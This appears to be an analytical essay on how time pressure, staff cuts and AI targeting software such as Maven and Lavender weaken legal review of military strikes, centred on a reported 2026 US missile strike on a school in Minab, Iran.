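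An approval can become wrong within minutes, so staff keep checking the target during the engagement. The duty to suspend an attack gives these checks legal force. Under the Joint Chiefs' doctrine, planned targets also go through the dynamic targeting steps, where staff confirm the earlier decisions and sometimes change or cancel them.

A machine reviewer could give a provisional answer within two seconds and keep working until the weapon is released. Each approval could list the facts it depends on and the time of the latest observation. For example, the reviewer might approve the strike on the lorry on the condition that the objects are rockets and the road is still empty, as it was at 4:04. If the lorry moved, someone entered the road or the observation became too old, the approval would lapse and the review would start again. In Kabul, the Corolla's arrival in the courtyard two minutes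 before the missile hit could have triggered a new check, but this would have helped only if the program or an analyst had spotted a child in the video.

Repeating the check every few seconds could do more harm than good. A two-second screen could run 300 times in ten minutes. If each run had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 95 per cent, so the system would wrongly flag almost every lawful strike. If the screen ran only when a relevant fact changed, say 20 times, the chance would be 18 per cent. Even this might be too high when troops urgently need support, so the designers might use the longer review to check any alarm when there is time.

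A late objection must also reach the people who are about to fire. The Joint Chiefs note that the crew has to receive and understand the order to attack, and the same is true of an order to stop. If that takes 15 seconds, an objection raised 10 seconds before release will arrive too late, unless the crew can steer the weapon away after releasing it.

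## How does pressure for speed make legal review shallower?

An army that reviews 1,000 targets a day and spends an hour on each needs about 42 reviewers on duty at all times, or 84 people on twelve-hour shifts. If it has only ten on duty, each target gets about 14 minutes. In general:

m = 1,440·R / N

Here m is the average number of minutes for each target, R is the number of reviewers on duty, N is the number of targets a day, and 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day.

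### The pace in Iran and Gaza

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, and reportedly over 13,000 in 38 days. The table compares this pace with the 1,500 targets a day that US Army leaders are preparing for in Europe. The last column assumes ten reviewers.

| | Targets a day | Reviewers on duty for an hour each | Minutes each with ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
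| Iran, first day | 1,000 | 42 | 14 |
| Iran, average over 38 days | 342 | 14 | 42 |
| Europe, planning figure | 1,500 | 63 | 10 |

The first-day figure probably exaggerates the pressure, because staff had known about many of the targets for years and could check them beforehand. Ten reviewers who started 48 hours before the war would have had 29 minutes for each target. But the figures leave out the proposed targets that staff reviewed and rejected.

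Even a lawyer who has enough time for the average workload can have a long queue, because requests arrive unevenly. Suppose requests for urgent strikes reach one lawyer at random times, four an hour on average, and each review takes about 12 minutes. The lawyer is then busy 80 per cent of the time. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait for an answer is the review time divided by the share of time the lawyer is free, or 12/0.2 = 60 minutes. If the lawyer cuts the average review to six minutes, the wait falls to 6/0.6 = 10 minutes. A lawyer with commanders waiting therefore has a strong reason to ask fewer questions, even if nobody orders them to hurry.

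The shortest reported checks come from Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham wrote in +972 Magazine about Lavender, software that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. His article is in the record of a US congressional hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. An Israeli intelligence officer told Abraham of spending about 20 seconds on each person the software marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Abraham's sources believed the software was wrong in about one case in ten.

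One person spending 20 seconds on each target could approve 1,000 in under six hours. But a reviewer who checks only the target's sex can catch the software's mistakes only when it has marked a woman, and will approve any male civilian it has marked. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined each target independently. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and their accounts cannot establish how common the 20-second check was.

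### How the questions change

Comparing a forecast with a fixed limit is much quicker than weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Abraham's sources said the army used such limits early in the war, allowing up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. An officer who applies such a limit does not have to ask what killing this particular militant would achieve. At the garage, a limit of ten deaths would allow a strike expected to kill eight people, whether the lorry carried two rockets or forty. Senior commanders can choose a limit without time pressure, and staff can apply it consistently, but proportionality depends on the military advantage from each attack.

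Thresholds also make it easy to produce more targets. Suppose a program scores people by how likely they are to be fighters. With a threshold of 0.9, it marks 100 people, five of whom are civilians. With a threshold of 0.7, it marks 250 people, 40 of whom are civilians. Changing this one setting adds 150 people, almost a quarter of them civilians, without anyone considering them individually.

Jones's interviews showed that people in a hurry also prefer yes-or-no questions. "Is this building on the target list?" takes a second to answer, while Huntley's question about how an analyst reached a conclusion takes longer because the analyst has to explain. For the school in Minab, the answer to the first question would have been yes. Asking when someone last looked at the building and what they saw would have been much more likely to expose the mistake.

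### Where the saved time goes

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, has said that AI tools can reduce work that took hours or days to seconds, and that people still make the final decisions on what to shoot (Democracy Now! broadcast the remarks). Whether this makes legal review deeper or shallower depends on how commanders use the time saved.

Suppose each review takes an hour, with 45 minutes to collect records and 15 to judge the case. Ten reviewers on duty around the clock can handle 240 targets a day. Software then cuts the time needed to collect records to five minutes.

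| | Minutes for each target | Minutes for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 240 targets a day, without the software | 60 | 15 |
| 240 targets a day, with it | 60 | 55 |
| 720 targets a day, with it | 20 | 15 |
| 1,440 targets a day, with it | 10 | 5 |

The software can therefore nearly quadruple the time reviewers have for judgement or, if commanders order enough strikes, cut it to a third. At 720 targets a day, each review is as deep as before, but tripling the number of targets triples the number of mistakes if the error rate stays the same. A claim such as the 97 per cent saving in the Scarlet Dragon exercise is hard to interpret without knowing how many more targets the staff had to handle.

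In Iran, much of the saved time seems to have gone into more strikes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation of the campaign. Palantir's Maven Smart System cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Yet staff had drastically less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts, because they had orders for an extensive assault.

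### Deferring to the machine

A hurried reviewer may accept a machine's answer because checking it takes longer. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), participants predicted how well students would perform. They could see a program's prediction and had between 10 and 25 seconds for each case. When the program was wrong, people with more time were more likely to reject its answer. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to start from a suggested answer and adjust it too little.

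The task in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) was closer to targeting. In two experiments, more than 500 people watched a rapid series of images, each marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to decide whether it was an enemy or a civilian. A robot gave its opinion before they made a final choice to fire or hold back.

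The robot's answers were random. When they differed from the participants' answers, the participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent. This happened even though they had committed to an answer before hearing the robot's, which is a common recommendation for preventing automation bias.

The images appeared for less than a second, so participants had good reason to doubt their memories and no evidence to recheck. The experiments did not compare short and long decision times. The results are better evidence that uncertain people defer to a machine than that time pressure makes them defer.

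Accepting a machine's answer can also be sensible, because it saves time and loses little accuracy if the machine is usually right. But a targeting officer in a hurry may not be able to tell which answers are wrong. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles with different kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed which kinds were most useful, and a person's tendency to over-rely on the AI was a key predictor of how they used it.

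The people in these experiments were not military lawyers, and nobody outranked them. In a headquarters, an officer who rejects a target may have to explain the delay to a commander, but may not have to explain an approval. Shoker and Dorsey object that standard tests of AI models reveal little about such settings. They add that developers optimise many language models to keep users engaged, which can encourage deference, and that people who rely on AI may gradually lose skills. An officer may therefore be worse at spotting a bad target after a year of approving machine-made ones than on the first day.

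### The Minab school strike

The Minab strike reportedly involved several of these pressures. The school was in session that morning. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the missiles were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which US warships fire. After the first explosion, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, but the second missile hit that room.

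Airwars (2026) recorded at least 157 people killed in the attack, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Just Security describes three missiles and Bloomberg two, while the Associated Press, in a reconstruction published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), could not verify how many had hit the school.

The number and timing of the missiles matter for the legal review. If staff launched the later missiles separately, they had a chance to check the first one's result and stop. They may not have had that chance if they had programmed the whole attack in advance. Just Security has called for the investigation to settle this question.

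#### A planned target

The school struck in Iran was almost certainly not a last-minute target. Former military leaders told Albergotti (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026) that the neighbouring naval compound would have been a deliberate target. It was probably on a list that US forces had compiled over decades. Central Command maintains this list, and military lawyers can scrutinise it. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, people would normally check each target again and, if they noticed anything odd, request a computer comparison of old and new satellite images.

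These former leaders described the usual practice but did not have the records of this strike. It is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison of the images.

Time pressure can also weaken the review of a planned strike. Staff may have approved the compound correctly when the building was still part of the base. Only a later check could have revealed that it had become a school, and staff would have had to make that check while working on hundreds of other targets just before the war.

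Several people handled the target. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US military with intelligence on foreign forces, had labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that label to set the coordinates without checking it against current images. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2026) version of a Washington Post report, one person said that staff had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area but did not know whether US forces had confused it with the building.

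It is not publicly known whether a lawyer reviewed this building in the days before the strike. Just Security argues that a legal review based on the agency's label would have missed the mistake. But under US doctrine, staff should consult all sources of intelligence instead of relying on an inherited entry.

#### What investigators reportedly found

According to Erfan, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed to the strike. A 2018 satellite image of the site already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Nobody responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike.

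Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. People in the experiments accepted a machine's output, whereas these staff may have treated the absence of a warning as a sign that the entry was sound. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. If both accounts are right, the staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not think its software was supposed to perform.

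A machine legal reviewer could create the same misunderstanding. If it checks the rules of engagement but not the age of the intelligence, a commander who sees no objection could assume that it checked both. Its designers could reduce this risk by having it list what it did not check beside every verdict.

Accounts of the AI's role differ. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists, and Albergotti thought AI would be unlikely to make that mistake. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not independently select or remove targets. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision.

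Software can recommend a building because of an old database entry, and a person can then approve the recommendation without checking the entry. Just Security warns that the software may have given the old entry "a false aura of analytical confidence". Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI mistook a school for a military target is too narrow, because AI can also amplify existing failures by changing how people make military and legal judgements.

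#### The legal dispute

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Just Security reaches a similar conclusion, because the building was fixed and anyone with commercial satellite images could see that it was a school. The United States and Israel also chose the day the war began, so they, rather than the enemy, set the deadline for checking the building.

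In March 2026, an article in Just Security expressed doubt that the strike was a war crime, because nobody in the targeting process appeared to have known about the school. It suggested that a US court-martial could instead consider dereliction of duty, which requires only negligence. A UN mission later said there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

After Just Security's analysis, reports emerged that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings. These reports could strengthen the case against those commanders, but the warnings were about the need for staff to update entries on Iranian targets and did not identify this building as a school.

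#### What remains unpublished

Most of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed officials. Admiral Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, but the military had not officially accepted responsibility by late September 2026. Members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's probe in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN found that the Pentagon had also delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

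Officials told Bloomberg in September that the main report had been nearly complete for months. It could show who last checked the entry, how long they had and whether a lawyer took part. Without those details, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how much of the failure came from the pace of the campaign and how much from a database that had been wrong for about ten years.

### Fewer people to object

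The Pentagon also had fewer people whose job was to question a target. On Hegseth's orders, it cut the staff of its civilian-harm units by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, according to Bloomberg.

If the one person left on Central Command's team had tried to check all 1,000 first-day targets in a twelve-hour shift, they would have had 43 seconds for each. The original team of ten would have had about seven minutes per target, which could be enough to compare a building with a recent image and an online map. The team did not have to review every target, so these figures only indicate scale, but a single specialist would have had to ignore most of the list.

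The Pentagon's inspector general reported on the department's civilian-harm policies in May 2026. Amnesty International USA's *Inspector General's Report Finds Pentagon Is Violating U.S. Law* (2026) interprets the report as confirming what Amnesty had alleged for a year, that the department was breaking the law by dismantling its protections against civilian harm. An official told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, that the administration also wanted to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but that Congress would first have to change the law that requires it.

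In February 2025, Hegseth dismissed senior judge advocates and said he did not want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks". The Pentagon later began a review of the JAG Corps, where military lawyers serve. If lawyers believe objecting could damage their careers, they may object less often even when they have plenty of time. This effect would be hard to measure because nobody records the objections lawyers decide not to make.

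At a Lantos Commission hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. If a rule requires only that a person approve each strike, a reviewer can satisfy it with a 20-second check.

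A bill that three House members introduced in July would go further and require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). At Minab, staff might have met that requirement by looking up the building in the official database, where they would have found the same outdated entry. To prevent that, the law would also have to require that the source be recent and independent of the data the AI used.

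### The case for speed

Delay can also lead to deaths, because missile crews who survive the first day of a war can fire on the second. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told ABC 17 News that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders must observe, decide and act. If only one side slows down, it may lose more soldiers and fight a longer war, which could also kill more civilians.

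David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, doubts that a civilian-protection system designed for counter-insurgency would work against an opponent such as China, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Reviewers could not study each target for days in a war of that size. The shortage of time is a good reason to simplify checks on missile launchers that are about to fire, but a much weaker reason to skip getting a new image of a building that has been on a target list for years.

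Some of the time that software saves used to go on clerical work rather than judgement. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that staff once needed eight or nine systems for work that Maven now does in one. Copying coordinates between systems does not make a strike more lawful, and it can introduce typing errors. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in target selection because it can examine huge amounts of data much faster than people can. Deptula told the same outlet that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process and AI that controls it. That distinction is harder to maintain when the person in charge has only a few seconds for each recommendation.

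Faster decisions need not be worse. In a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH, people and programs planned responses to simulated battle problems. The Air Force reported that in one round, programs produced plans up to 90 per cent faster than people, and 97 per cent of the best program's plans were viable. People working alone took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans were viable.

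The 97 per cent figure, however, is for the best program. Major General Robert Claude said in September 2025 that in an earlier round software had produced ten plans in about ten seconds, compared with three in 16 minutes for people, but that not all of the software's plans were viable. The published scores measured whether plans made tactical sense, not whether they were lawful. Cutting 90 per cent from a 19-minute task saves about 17 minutes, which would be enough for Huntley's questions if the commander gave that time to the lawyer.

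Better software might have prevented the Minab strike. Albergotti argues that a closer look at satellite images, or an internet search, could have revealed the school. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps could flag similar errors for people to check. A program could check 1,000 targets this way while a human team was still working on the first few.

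According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven software. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. The military also uses more public information and has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

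These changes use computing speed to examine each target more thoroughly. But Maven still cannot correct the official intelligence databases, so a person has to investigate each flag and update the entry. If 5 per cent of 1,000 targets were flagged and each flag took an hour to resolve, the work would take 50 hours, slightly more than four analysts working twelve-hour shifts could complete in a day.
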